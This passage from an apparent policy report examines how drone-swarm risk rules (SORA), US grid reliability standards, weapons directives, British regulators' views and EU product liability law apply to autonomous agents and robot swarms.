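| 6. Plan how to avoid other aircraft | The drones need a basic way to detect and avoid crewed aircraft |
| 7. Find the SAIL | Ground class 4 and air class b give SAIL III |
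| 8. Contain the drones | The team checks who lives near the search area and how reliably the drones stay inside it |
| 9. Meet the safety objectives | The team shows that its equipment, training and procedures are good enough for SAIL III |
| 10. Assemble the case | The team submits all of this to the aviation authority |

A search may also involve a rescue helicopter. If the authority raised the air risk to class c for that reason, the operation would be rated SAIL IV, the level Giacomossi and colleagues assume for their search-and-rescue swarm.

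The number of drones appears in the first step but has no effect on the scores. SORA associates SAIL III with about one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours and SAIL IV with one per 10,000. Twenty drones on a four-hour search fly for 80 hours in total, so the chance that at least one goes out of control is

1 − e^(−80/1,000) ≈ 8 per cent at SAIL III

or about 0.8 per cent at SAIL IV. Most such failures over an empty hillside would hurt nobody. But the sum leaves out shared software faults.

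Giacomossi and colleagues use a civil aviation target for crashes that is a thousand times stricter than the SAIL IV figure. SORA's ground and air risk scores do not cover collisions between the operator's own drones, so a swarm operator has to add that hazard to the safety case, and the authority has to know to ask for it.

### Changing settings on the power grid

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them mandatory. Several of these standards would affect an agent that can change settings.

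| Standard | What it requires | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 and CIP-007 | Control network connections, accounts and open ports | The utility must limit what the agent can reach |
| CIP-010 | Authorise and document changes to the recorded configuration of important systems | The agent can't freely install software or open ports |
| PRC-027 | Follow a set process for the settings of protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment | The agent can't retune a relay on its own initiative |
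| PER-003 | Staff real-time control positions with certified operators | The agent can't replace those operators |

PRC-027 is the biggest obstacle to fast action. If a new relay setting affects equipment that another company owns, the two companies must first exchange information about it, because relays have to trip in the right order to stop a local fault from spreading. An agent can't complete that exchange in seconds.

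Isolating an office laptop would raise few of these problems. For grid equipment, a utility might authorise a short list of changes in advance and have the agent record each one, but the utility would still have to convince its auditors that this satisfied CIP-010. These standards don't apply to the water utility.

### Weapons

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and before use in the field. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't govern a military version of the utility's agent. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be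 binding.

### What British regulators want to see

In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers in Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. The bodies covered workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports what participants said without attributing views to particular bodies.

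They wanted the safety case to begin early in the design and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. It should state what the team assumes about the robot and its surroundings, and show that the team considered several designs. Tests should combine simulation with physical trials, starting in restricted areas. They also wanted proof that operators can intervene, and that the safety system is independent of the AI.

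The prototype nuclear inspection robot would fall short of that last request, because its monitor shares a laser scanner and a computer with its navigation software. Another suggestion, from the discussion of nuclear robots, was to limit safety claims to the parts of the system that are autonomous and use proven technology elsewhere. This is practical for a single robot but helps less with a swarm, whose hazards may arise from interactions between robots.

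The workshop participants asked for evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function. A developer would learn from the report what kinds of evidence to bring, but not how much would be enough, because it gives no failure rates or numbers of tests.

### Rules, permissions and goals

The one-pilot rule is prescriptive, which makes it easy to understand and enforce. But it allows a pilot to fly one badly maintained drone and forbids flying two well-tested ones at once without a waiver.

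Waivers and SORA let regulators judge each operation individually. This suits unfamiliar systems, because the regulator can limit where they fly and tighten the conditions after an incident. But each application takes time, and the outcome depends on whether the assessor notices risks that the form leaves out, such as collisions within the swarm.

British health and safety law is largely goal-based. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. A duty like this applies to a swarm without amendment. However, the employer has to decide how much precaution is enough, and the Nimrod safety case showed that such reasoning can be badly wrong when nobody checks it.

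Most regimes mix these approaches. The Machinery Regulation sets broad goals for learning machines but also requires manufacturers to make it possible to keep certain records for a fixed period. For swarms, case-by-case authorisation based on an assurance case seems best for now, with firm rules for simple matters such as logs, stop controls and incident reports. Each authorised operation could also give regulators some of the experience they need before they set common limits for group behaviour.

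### Who answers for a mixed swarm?

Suppose an events company in the EU combines ten cloakroom robots from one maker with ten from another. A robot from the first maker loses radio contact and stops, as designed. A robot from the second maker was programmed on the assumption that nearby robots will keep moving, so it swerves round the stopped robot and injures a guest, even though neither robot has broken down.

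If the twenty robots work as a whole, the events company could count as the manufacturer of the combined machine under the Machinery Regulation, because a manufacturer can be someone who puts a machine into service for their own use. The company would then have had to assess how the two types of robot interact.

The company's position is less clear if it added robots to a finished swarm supplied by another firm. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on a manufacturer's duties, but the term covers only unplanned changes that create or increase a risk and require certain new protective measures, such as guards that need changes to the safety control system. Adding robots might not qualify if the resulting risk needs only a software correction.

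The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can divide it among themselves afterwards.

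The guest's best argument would probably be that the combination was defective, and that claim would again be against the company that assembled it. In an open swarm that strangers' robots can join during a mission, there may be no such company. The operator who let them join would then be the most obvious target for a negligence claim under national law. Researchers at the Manchester workshop also listed liability for failures of autonomous systems as an unresolved challenge.

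Any of these claims would depend on records. The European Union requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data on their safety decisions and that the data be kept for one year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. An injured person generally has three years to bring a product liability claim, so the data may be gone before they sue. Before their robots first work together, the owners of a mixed swarm should therefore agree who may update the robots. They should also keep logs timed by a common clock for at least as long as someone could sue.
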